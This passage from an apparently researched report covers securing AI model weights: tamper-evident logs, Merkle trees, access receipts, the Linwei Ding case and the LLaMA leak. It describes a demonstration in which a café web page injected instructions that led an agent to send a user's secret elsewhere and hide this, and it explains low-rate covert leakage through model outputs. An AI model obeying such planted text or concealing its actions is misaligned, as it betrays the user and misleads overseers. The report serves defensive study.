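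A company that serves a model from several data centres needs fast connections to send the weights to each of them. At 10 GB a day, a 1 TB model would take more than three months to reach a new site. The company will almost certainly exempt these transfers from the limit, which gives a thief an obvious route to attack. It can narrow the exemption by opening the connection only for an approved transfer, to a fixed destination, with the weights encrypted for that site. A thief at the receiving site would still face that site's own limit on outbound data.

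Video is harder to limit because customers legitimately receive so much of it. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that assemble images, voice and video, so that the language model's servers need only a narrow connection. This doesn't help if the valuable model produces the video itself, since its weights have to be on servers with a wide connection. Rinberg's check may not help much either, as the team tested it only on text.

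A limit on outbound data also protects only large files. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and then needs only the key. At 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens to leak, or roughly 30 answers of the length in that test. No practical bandwidth limit could stop a 32-byte key from leaving, so the owner has to control who receives it.

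## Access receipts and tamper-evident logs: proving who was given the key

Anyone who holds the key can read the weights, so an owner's closest substitute for a record of who read them is a record of who received the key. That record is good evidence only if nobody has altered it and nobody could get the key without being recorded. Cryptography is very good at exposing alterations, but it does little to ensure that everyone who gets the key is recorded.

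### What an ordinary log proves

An ordinary audit log is a file or database table to which a program adds a line for each event. Anyone who can write to the log can also change its past entries. *memorywire* (2026), a design for managing what AI agents keep in memory, has this weakness. Its software only adds rows to the audit table, but the table is in a single database file, and anyone with write access to that file can edit or delete rows. The paper lists two motives for doing so, hiding an action and inventing one to frame somebody else.

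An ordinary log is therefore decent evidence against an engineer who can't alter it, but poor evidence against the administrator who runs it. This is a serious limitation because administrators often also have the easiest access to the weights.

Logs can also expire before anyone discovers an intrusion. Sachde describes a design that uses a cloud provider's activity logs to show how a signing key was used, and notes that those logs last 400 days. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for an estimated 14 months, or about 425 days, so a log with a 400-day limit would have lost the entries from their first few weeks by the time they were discovered.

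### Chaining the entries together

A hash chain makes alterations visible. Each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, and the software calculates the new entry's hash from its text and that stored hash together. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, a log of key releases might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, key to server 12 | none | A41F |
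| 2 | 09:40, key to server 31 | A41F | 7C02 |
| 3 | 11:15, key to server 12 | 7C02 | E9B6 |

Suppose an administrator changes "server 31" to "server 30" in entry 2. The entry's text no longer produces the hash 7C02, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. If he also corrects that hash, it no longer matches the one stored in entry 3, and he has to correct every later hash in the log.

Chaining log entries takes very little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, a small logging library for AI workflows, Nakrani (2026) measured 22 microseconds per entry, or about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. He also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 test logs, and the check caught every change. As he points out, the mathematics guarantees this result, so the test mainly shows that his software has no obvious bugs.

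Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage can alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. In his benchmark, recording 100,000 entries took about four seconds, so a forger could rebuild a log of that length in seconds. Removing the most recent entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. Both changes can be detected if someone whom the forger can't control has a copy of the latest hash, since the forged log won't contain it.

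### Proving one entry out of a million

An outsider checking a single entry in a hash chain needs every entry between it and the latest hash. Verifying a million entries would take only about 12 seconds at Nakrani's speed, but an AI company won't want to show an auditor or a court that many entries about its staff and servers. A Merkle tree lets the company prove that one entry is in the log while revealing only hashes of the others.

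Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. The log's software builds the tree in four steps:

1. It hashes each entry separately, which gives a, b, c, d, e, f and j.
2. It hashes neighbours together. From a and b it gets g, from c and d it gets h, and from e and f it gets i. The last hash, j, has no partner yet.
3. From g and h it gets k, and from i and j it gets l.
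4. From k and l it gets a single root hash, which the log signs and publishes.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the owner gives the checker the entry and the hashes c, g and l. The checker hashes the entry to get d, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h to get k, and combines k with l. If the result equals the published root, the log contains that entry exactly as shown. To cheat, the owner would have to find a different entry that leads to the same root, which nobody knows how to do with a modern hash function.

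This list of hashes is called an inclusion proof. It stays short because each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root, k, when the log had four entries. When the log has seven, the owner sends the auditor l, the hash covering the three new entries. If k and l combine to give the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. For a log of a million entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

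### Outside witnesses

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, showing the auditor one that includes the suspicious key release and the board of directors one that omits it. Each log grows properly and passes every test, so the auditor and the board can detect this split view only by comparing roots.

Independent witnesses can compare versions of the log on readers' behalf. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that a witness checks that each new root is consistent with the last one it received, then adds its own signature. If readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed, the operator can't maintain two versions of the log without the witnesses' help. A witness receives only hashes, so an AI company could give the job to an auditor or even a competitor.

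The witnesses' own signing keys then become worth stealing. According to transparency.dev, misuse of a witness's key is harder to detect than misuse of the log's key, because witnesses don't store the roots they have signed. One project protects witness keys with custom hardware, and transparency.dev proposes confidential computing for witnesses in the cloud. Keys in the cloud would then be exposed to the physical attacks on encrypted memory, although a thief would have to attack several witnesses as well as the log.

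The web already relies on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate from a certification authority, which vouches that a particular public key belongs to the bank's site. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for the bank's name to someone else. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where the bank can look for any in its name that it didn't request. Laurie and colleagues say the logs detect bad certificates but don't prevent an authority from issuing them.

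Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log their certificates, because browsers can refuse those without a log's signed promise to include them. This check works because a forged certificate is useful only when someone shows it to a browser. A thief can run stolen weights on their own machine without anyone checking for a receipt, so the owner has to enforce logging earlier, when the thief asks for the key.

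Timing matters more for weights than for certificates. Apple gives the certificate logs it accepts up to 24 hours to add an entry they have promised. If a log of access to weights allowed the same delay, a thief with a fast connection could copy a terabyte of weights in 13 minutes and use the remaining time to try to stop the entry from appearing.

### Which reads can be recorded

It would be ideal to log every read of the weights, but a running model reads them far too often. Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. To serve one customer at 40 tokens a second, the GPU has to read

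70 GB × 40 = 2,800 GB, or 2.8 TB, per second.

That is nearly 700 million reads a second in 4-kilobyte blocks, about 15,000 times as many as Nakrani's library could record. Logging every file a computer opens is more realistic but still demanding. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing tamper-evident systems lose a lot of data under heavy load. A thief could exploit this by keeping the machine busy during the theft.

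The practical events to record are key releases and model loads, which may happen only once every few weeks on a given server. A company with 10,000 servers that each reload the model twice a month would log about 670 entries a day.

An entry also has to identify the weights precisely, since "the latest model" could mean any of dozens of checkpoints. A Merkle tree can do this as well. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in protected virtual machines, divides the weights file into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a tree over them, whose 32-byte root identifies the whole model. Tinfoil includes the root in the machine's attestation, and the operating system checks every block against it while the model loads. Loading takes about 80% longer, but the checks stop once the weights are in the GPU's memory, so the model answers at full speed.

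Tinfoil designed this to assure customers that they are getting the model they asked for. It doesn't hide the weights by itself, but the company says an owner can also encrypt the disk and release the key only to an attested machine. A receipt for that release could use the same root to identify the weights.

### What a receipt contains

An access receipt for the researcher who wanted a checkpoint could have these fields:

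| Field | Contents | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Root hash of the checkpoint | Whoever stored the checkpoint |
| Machine | Chip's ID and attestation | The chip's maker |
| Program | Hash of the software that receives the key | The attestation |
| Destination | Public key that encrypted the weights' key | The key service |
| Requester | The researcher, or an agent working for her | Her own signature |
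| Approver | The second person who agreed | That person's own signature |
| Reason | "Find out why arithmetic got worse" | Nobody but the researcher |
| Time and number | When the release happened and its place in the log | The log and its witnesses |

The key service should sign the whole receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that when an AI agent calls an outside service, the service should sign the record, because it sees the call directly and has less reason to misreport it than the agent or its operator. The key service has a similar relationship to the researcher requesting a key. However, the same company usually runs the key service and employs the researcher, so the service isn't independent of a thief who administers it.

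This is why the researcher and her approver should sign too, with keys the key service doesn't hold. An administrator who controls the service could still release the key to himself, but he couldn't forge a receipt showing that the researcher had asked for it. If receipts didn't need her signature, she could plausibly deny any entry with her name on it, and an honest employee would have no good defence against a false entry.

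A public list of receipts would show thieves whom to bribe. *Notarized Agents* proposes encrypting each receipt with the owner's public key before adding it to a public log. Outsiders can then check that the log is intact without reading the receipts, and the owner can decrypt a particular receipt for a court.

Most receipts would not name a researcher, because a server that restarts requests the key automatically and the service releases it under a standing rule. It then matters who wrote or changed that rule. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a key service that handles this well, though for user data. The service runs in a TEE and gives keys only to programs named in its access policies. A public log contains its software and a hash of every policy, and a user's device won't encrypt data for the service unless it can verify both. If a developer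 did the same for weights, an intruder who gave himself permission to decrypt them would leave a permanent record of the change.

### Recording the release before making it

The service also needs to write the log entry before it releases the key. Otherwise, a thief can crash the service between the two steps and get the key without leaving a record. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system called CORDE that writes the entry first. CORDE protects users' data, not weights, but the same steps would work for a key.

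In CORDE, an AI agent runs inside a TEE and sometimes has to send data from a user's conversation to an outside service, such as a search engine. The agent first submits the exact data, the recipient and a reason to a separate ledger. It sends the data to the service only after the ledger confirms that the entry is permanent.

The ledger numbers each user's entries consecutively. When a user asks for her records, the ledger signs the latest number together with a random value she has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. If the latest number is 57, she should receive entries 1 to 57, and a gap means someone has withheld an entry.

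CORDE prevents split views without relying on witnesses. The ledger generates its own signing key inside a TEE, and the machine that runs the agent is tied to that one ledger. The user checks this link before sending any data. The ledger also holds the key to saved conversations and gives it only to machines tied to it. A company that protected its weights this way would combine the key service and the log, so the only program able to release the key would also record each release.

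Shiina and colleagues measured an average of 43 milliseconds per entry, about 2,000 times as long as Nakrani's hash chain takes. Much of the difference probably comes from the network and the need for three machines to agree on each entry. The delay hardly matters for a model that takes minutes to load. The ledger handled about 880 entries a second, so 10,000 servers restarting together would all get their receipts in about 11 seconds.

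Reliability is a bigger problem. A company whose key service can't run without its log can't load its models while the log is down. If too many of CORDE's ledger machines fail at once, the ledger loses its signing key and users can no longer verify their old records. A developer would want backups of both the log and the key to the weights, but each backup of the key gives thieves another copy to steal.

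CORDE also assumes that the company running it won't cheat where users could find out, for fear of losing their trust. That is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but an employee with an offer from a foreign government may accept the risk of being caught.

### Apple's and Google's logs

Apple runs the best-known public log for an AI service. When an iPhone feature needs a larger model than the phone can run, the phone sends the request to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that nobody at Apple can read the request there. The log is append-only and lists the hashes of all the software these servers run. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log, so Apple can't use a program that copies requests without its hash appearing there. Apple also publishes the software for inspection, and its *Security research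 on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency.

Apple's log lists every program allowed to read a request but does not record actual reads. Apple deliberately gave the servers no general-purpose logging, because logs of requests could leak private data, and no remote shell through which an administrator could log in. A weight owner has different needs but could usefully keep a similar list of permitted programs. An insider who wanted to release the key to a malicious program would first have to add the program to a list that other people watch.

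In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware it uses for the service. A key service could use such a ledger as its list of approved chips. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), an audit report by Ernst & Young, covers Apple's controls over server setup, which a log of software can't verify.

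Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of it, including the cryptography of its transparency log. For the first release, Google's external check was an auditor's assessment of the design, so users have to trust the auditor.

Two other Google products are closer to access receipts. Google Cloud's Access Transparency gives customers a record of when Google's staff accessed their data and why. Key Access Justifications attaches a reason to a request to use a customer's encryption key, so the customer can refuse it. A developer who rents Google's servers could use both to see some of what Google's staff do, but would have to rely on Google for the reasons. Neither product is meant to track the developer's own employees, and a justification doesn't show what happened to the data after the customer allowed its decryption.

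It is unclear whether any frontier developer issues signed receipts for access to its weights, since a company could easily keep such records without announcing them. They don't seem to be a standard expectation. A RAND table lists 19 controls related to model weights, including encryption, backups and door badges, but no log of who read the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark does have security staff sample the traffic to and from the weights.

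Some products called receipts record what a model answered rather than who had its weights. *Inference Receipts* (2026), from the company Invariant Systems, ties a model's identity and settings to the text it produced. The scheme assumes that the issuer records each answer honestly.

### Reads that leave no entry

A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is in the log and that nobody has removed it since, but not that every read has an entry. If a thief copies the weights from an old unencrypted backup, the log will be intact and signed by the witnesses but contain no record of the theft.

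A log of key releases covers every read only if several things are true at once:

- Every copy of the weights is encrypted, including backups and training checkpoints.
- No copy of the key exists outside the key service.
- The service can't release the key without making an entry.
- The machine that receives the key can't pass on the key or the decrypted weights.
- The hardware protection on that machine holds.

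The first condition usually fails during training, and the last fails against a technician with the right equipment or a forged attestation.

The fourth is hard to guarantee because software is complicated. Shiina and colleagues wrote a checker to confirm that no code in their agent could send out data without a log entry. Only 184 lines handle private data, but those lines use other libraries, so the checker had to examine 41,622 low-level statements. The check took less than eight minutes, and everything passed. However, it didn't cover vLLM, the program that runs the model and, on a real server, holds the weights. The researchers trusted vLLM not to leak.

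A machine that has received the key can decrypt the same file again a month later without generating a second receipt. The owner can re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but the old key still decrypts any copy of the old file that a thief has kept.

These gaps limit what a log can prove about a suspect. Suppose weights leak, the log shows that one person received the key that month, and the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the weights left by an unlogged route. On the log alone, the suspect can't be more than 70% likely to be the source, however good the cryptography is. The 30% is invented, but a real company would have to estimate this figure, and a defence lawyer would ask about it. Closing off unlogged routes therefore helps attribution more than adding witnesses to a log that already has some, and it also makes the weights harder to steal.

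Decoys can catch some reads that a log misses. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a fake model file that raises an alarm when someone loads it. The decoy uses Pickle, a common Python file format that can contain code as well as data. The defender adds code that looks up a unique internet address, which alerts a monitoring service. The model otherwise works normally. Since no honest employee has a reason to open the file, there should be few false alarms.

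The alarm goes off only when the thief loads the copied file, and by then he may have taken the real weights too. If he loads the file on a machine with no internet connection, the lookup fails and the alarm never goes off. The trick also depends on a file format that NVIDIA itself considers less secure than alternatives such as safetensors. A careful thief is unlikely to trigger the alarm, which fits the low opinion many of RAND's experts had of such traps.

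A decoy key might work better. The owner could register a key for a model that doesn't exist and raise an alarm whenever anyone requests that key. This works with any file format and alerts the owner before the thief has read anything, but it catches only thieves who use the key service.

### From an account to a person

Even a complete log identifies accounts, machines and signing keys. An investigator who wants to name a thief has to connect these to a person:

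| What happened | What the receipt shows | What else an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher copied the weights | She received the key | Evidence that the weights left, such as network records |
| A hacker used her stolen password | She received the key | Evidence of who was using her account |
| One of five administrators used a shared account | The account received the key | Door records, shift schedules, devices |
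| Her AI agent followed a hacker's instructions | The agent, and perhaps the researcher, received the key | The agent's saved prompts and web pages |

The first two receipts are identical, although she is the thief in one case and a victim in the other. Stolen logins are common. Apple notes that ransomware gangs routinely try to steal administrators' credentials because these give access to so much. A physical security key that she has to touch for each request helps a good deal, since a remote hacker can't touch it. But malware on her laptop could show her one request while sending another for her to approve.

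Even if the account's owner was the one using it, the receipt proves only that she had access. She may have needed the checkpoint for her work, and so may everyone else on the list. A hidden mark in the weights, of the kind Brown and colleagues tested, could narrow down the source of a leak. If the loading software wrote the receipt's number into each copy, investigators could trace a leaked file to one release, provided the mark survived and someone found the file.

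Shared accounts are easier to deal with, because the owner can ban them and have the key service refuse any request that lacks an individual's signature. Colleagues can still lend each other their security keys.

Agents are the hardest case, as a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues shows. A user told an agent a secret and asked it not to share it. She later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address and not to mention it, and the agent did so. It told her only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the secret. The reason recorded there was "execute the model-selected external tool", which was true but didn't explain why the agent had sent the secret. To find the cause, a second agent had to read the saved conversation, including the page with the hidden instruction.

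## The Linwei Ding case: a theft from Google that the records proved afterwards

Investigators may not be able to tell from a complete log of an AI agent's requests why the agent made them. Prosecutors had the same difficulty with Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 to May 2023, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. Google's systems logged the uploads as they happened, but nobody at the company noticed them until the end of 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

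The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of secrets about the machines that train and run Google's models. They cover Google's own AI chips (called TPUs), its GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. None of the charges concerned model weights, so the documents could help a competitor build a data centre but wouldn't give it a model.

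The files Ding took were also far smaller than a set of weights. Even at a generous megabyte per page, his 14,000 or so pages would come to 14 gigabytes, about a seventieth of a 1 TB model. Spread over the year he spent uploading, that is about 40 megabytes a day, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day on outbound data would not have slowed him.

### How many files?

Reports of the case give very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

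| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the first indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the second indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything the government said he transferred |
| 105 documents, more than 2,000 pages | The part the government called trade secrets |

The first two figures describe the same uploads. Prosecutors raised the number when they replaced the original four counts of theft with seven counts of theft and seven of espionage. Mint still used the lower figure when it reported the sentence. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) referred to 14,000 files, while other reports say 14,000 pages. The trial centered on the 105 documents, about a twelfth of what he took.

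### How the copying escaped notice

According to the indictment, Google had systems to monitor its staff closely. It logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and it collected badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication records in a database. Automated tools and human analysts searched this database for signs of malicious activity.

Ding's job gave him permission to read the documents, so he didn't have to break into anything. He copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that this removed the details the company's monitoring software relied on, such as the author's identity and the folder a document came from. According to The Wire China, the software also had to sift through the roughly 3 trillion data points Google recorded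 each day on its employees' activity, including six million uploads and downloads.

At that rate, and counting each document as one event, roughly one in 1.7 million transfers was Ding's. A filter that wrongly flagged one transfer in 10,000 would produce 600 false alarms a day. The log was complete enough to convict him once someone knew to search for his name, but too large for anyone to find him by reading it.

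Ding's lawyers said that he had kept notes since his first day at Google and copied them to remember his own work. The copying would have removed the labels whatever his motive. Theft of weights is usually easier to catch, because a filter can look for large transfers instead of labels.

### Three weeks in December

Google's first alert was about a different, much smaller upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China raising money for his start-up, Zhisuan, Ding uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

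An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called Ding by video on 8 December, at nine in the morning in California and one in the morning in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. Ding denied having another job, then signed an affidavit that he had deleted all his copies of Google's confidential information, and Fuller closed the case.

The logs of the earlier uploads already existed, but Google apparently didn't search them until three weeks later. In the meantime, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* dates this to less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the affidavit.

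Google also had an alarm, the "Impossible Location Signal", that was supposed to go off when an employee's badge and internet address were in different places. While Ding was in China, he had an intern scan his badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google told them to return to the office. If so, an alarm based on badges may have gone off too often to be much use.

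Google discovered the main theft because of an outsider. On about 29 December, it learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, which is fair for the 66 files but overstates the company's role in discovering the rest.

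| Date | Event | Days since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload | 0 |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload to the first account | 346 |
| 2 December 2023 | 66 files to a second account | 560 |
| 8 December 2023 | Ding signs the affidavit | 566 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google finds the earlier uploads | 587 |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home | 595 |
| 7 January 2024 | Date of his one-way flight to Beijing | 596 |

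Google therefore took more than 19 months to discover the first copy, and the main series of uploads had ended nearly eight months before that discovery. If Google had kept its logs for only 400 days, as some cloud services do, the oldest would have dated from late November 2022. They would have missed the nearly 600 documents Ding uploaded between May and July of that year, which included 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets. The files in his account would still have been evidence, but Google might not have known to look for them.

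Two days after resigning, Ding tried to open a series of internal documents, and Google's access rules stopped him from opening some of them.

### From the account to the man

Ding's lawyers admitted the copying rather than blame a hacker for the uploads from his account, as a suspect in another case might. One of them, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that he had taken the notes and started a business in China, and asked what connected the two. A tamper-evident log would therefore have added little to the case.

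The other evidence would still have made it hard to blame a hacker. The FBI obtained a warrant for Ding's accounts and found the files there. Google's cameras had filmed the intern using Ding's badge. The morning after Google suspended Ding's access, it recorded him entering campus with a guest badge. Half an hour later, his work laptop logged someone deleting thousands of the exported PDFs and emptying the trash. These records mattered more because the judge excluded Ding's interview with FBI agents, who hadn't read him his rights.

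His lawyers argued instead that the documents weren't trade secrets. In US law, information qualifies only if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence claimed more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that part of the information was already public in patents. A defence expert also found it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system from the documents. Prosecutors replied that the documents would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years.

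The jury sided with the prosecutors after about three hours, but the defense's argument could still matter to a company that stores checkpoints on a shared drive. Strict limits on who may read the weights, such as RAND's cap of 100 people at SL3, reduce the number of possible thieves and also help a prosecutor show that the weights were a secret.

### Intent in April, contacts in November

Both crimes require proof of the thief's intent or knowledge. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that the theft would harm Google. For economic espionage, they also had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one.

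They had plenty of evidence that Ding wanted the Chinese state's support. In November 2023 he circulated slides that cited national AI policy. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo from that month set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

All of this happened after Ding had stopped uploading to his first account. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Judge Vince Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutor Casey Boome answered that Ding could have formed the plan as early as May 2022. Boome's colleague Molly Priedeman had also told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential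 investors asked for technical details. That is good evidence of a commercial motive, but seeking investors in China doesn't show that he intended to benefit the Chinese government.

The download in December 2023 fits the timing much better, since Ding was courting state bodies by then. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that Judge Chhabria doubted the download could count as theft, because Ding had already stolen the documents and was moving them to another device. Chhabria also thought the prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the prosecutors could have fixed that with a few sentences.

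On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts. His ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) infers from the ruling that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he was stealing for a state.

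The evidence for each claim in the case looks like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ding copied the files | Upload logs, files in his account | Not disputed |
| They were trade secrets | Experts, Google's security measures | The jury agreed |
| He meant to benefit someone other than Google | Start-up plans, messages, lies to Google | The jury agreed |
| He meant to benefit the Chinese government when he uploaded them | Slides, applications and contacts from months later | The judge found it insufficient |
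| Someone else received the secrets | None offered at trial | Not needed for a conviction |

More precise logs would not have saved the espionage counts. The dates in the logs helped the defence, because they placed most of the copying well before Ding's contacts with the state. Access receipts that asked for a reason would not have saved those counts either, since Ding would have been very unlikely to give his real one.

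The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

### Twelve months less a day

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to NDTV Profit. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, so one figure is presumably wrong.

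The maximum was ten years for each theft count, but the standard range was zero to six months. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) explains that the defence had argued for this range on the grounds that Google suffered no actual loss. The defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. Ding's lawyers added that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and might have to leave the United States. They thought that these consequences and the publicity were enough to deter others.

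Chhabria disagreed and went above the range. He said he found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow", both because the theft was serious and because of the effect such a sentence would have on Ding and on other people who might be tempted. Prosecutors had presented the case as a warning from the start. After the verdict, the US attorney Craig Missakian said the jury had sent a clear message that such thefts wouldn't go unpunished. If the prosecutors' appeal succeeds, it would restore convictions that carry up to 15 years each.

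The argument about loss should worry owners of weights, because an owner who catches the thief early may not have lost a single customer. The hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training a model would give prosecutors a stronger claim about the value of what the thief took, but a court would still have to decide how much of that value counts as a loss.

The financial penalties in Ding's sentence were small compared with what he hoped to gain. Restitution and the larger fine add up to about $214,000, or roughly 14 months of the salary that another Chinese start-up, Rongshu, had offered him in 2022. MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that accepted Zhisuan, normally paid $300,000 for a 7% stake, which values a company at $4.3 million. That value existed only on paper, and Zhisuan has since collapsed. Still, anyone who expected such a gain and thought Google would probably never notice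 would have little to fear from a financial penalty of that size, although prison, the end of a career and possible deportation are much more serious.

He also nearly escaped punishment. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight, only about a week after Google received the tip. If he had stayed in China in December, American courts would probably never have tried him.

We can't measure deterrence from one case, because people who were tempted but held back don't appear in court records. Ding's sentence also came too late to influence his own decision. The case does show that monitoring didn't stop at least one employee who had reason to know about it. He had someone scan his badge, which suggests that he took the risk of exposure seriously enough to hide his absence but not to give up the start-up.

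### Punishing the backers

In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five companies connected with Ding, under a law against significant theft of American trade secrets. The companies were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three others linked to MiraclePlus. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified measures in response.

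These sanctions didn't require proving to a jury that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. They can do little to Zhisuan, which his lawyers describe as defunct, but MiraclePlus backs companies that are still growing. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, although the indictment alleges that Ding signed over a 7% stake to one of its affiliates. Investors who might fund a future theft could fear sanctions more than a year in prison for an engineer, especially if the sanctions freeze assets or cut off access to banks.

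### Other insiders

Courts have punished other insiders more severely. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a company in Southern California, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files, and the secrets included military technology for detecting missile launches. That probably explains much of the difference from Ding's sentence, but the difference also makes it hard for an employee thinking of stealing weights to predict the penalty. As in Ding's case, prosecutors could count the files only after the files had left the company.

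In an earlier case involving Google, prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison for Anthony Levandowski, who had left the company in early 2016. One reason they gave was "the need to deter similar conduct in the future" (*United States' Sentencing Memo*, 2020). Ding began uploading files less than two years after that request, so the case didn't deter him if he had heard of it.

The OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 allegedly bugged a conference room, which file logs wouldn't show. Prosecutors claim that he hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If that is true, door records might show who entered the room, but only a search of the room could have stopped the recording.

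## The LLaMA and Miqu leaks: tracing a leaked model to its source

Google's investigators already had a suspect when they searched the company's records for what he had taken, but a developer whose private model turns up on a public website has to find out who leaked it. Meta and the French company Mistral have both been in this position. Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA models in 2023, and one of Mistral's models appeared online in 2024 under the name Miqu. Each company had something that might have helped identify the leaker, but neither seems to have named anyone publicly.

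### LLaMA: a download link left in the torrent

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It didn't publish the weights, but sent a download link to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

About a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March.

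While downloading the torrent, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known on GitHub as shawwn, grew impatient and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working link to Meta's server. Presser concluded that the leaker had accidentally included the personal link Meta had sent them. He told his followers about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He started work on a replacement and had a full copy on another server 90 minutes later. His published script had fetched all four models, 235 gigabytes, in 98 minutes.

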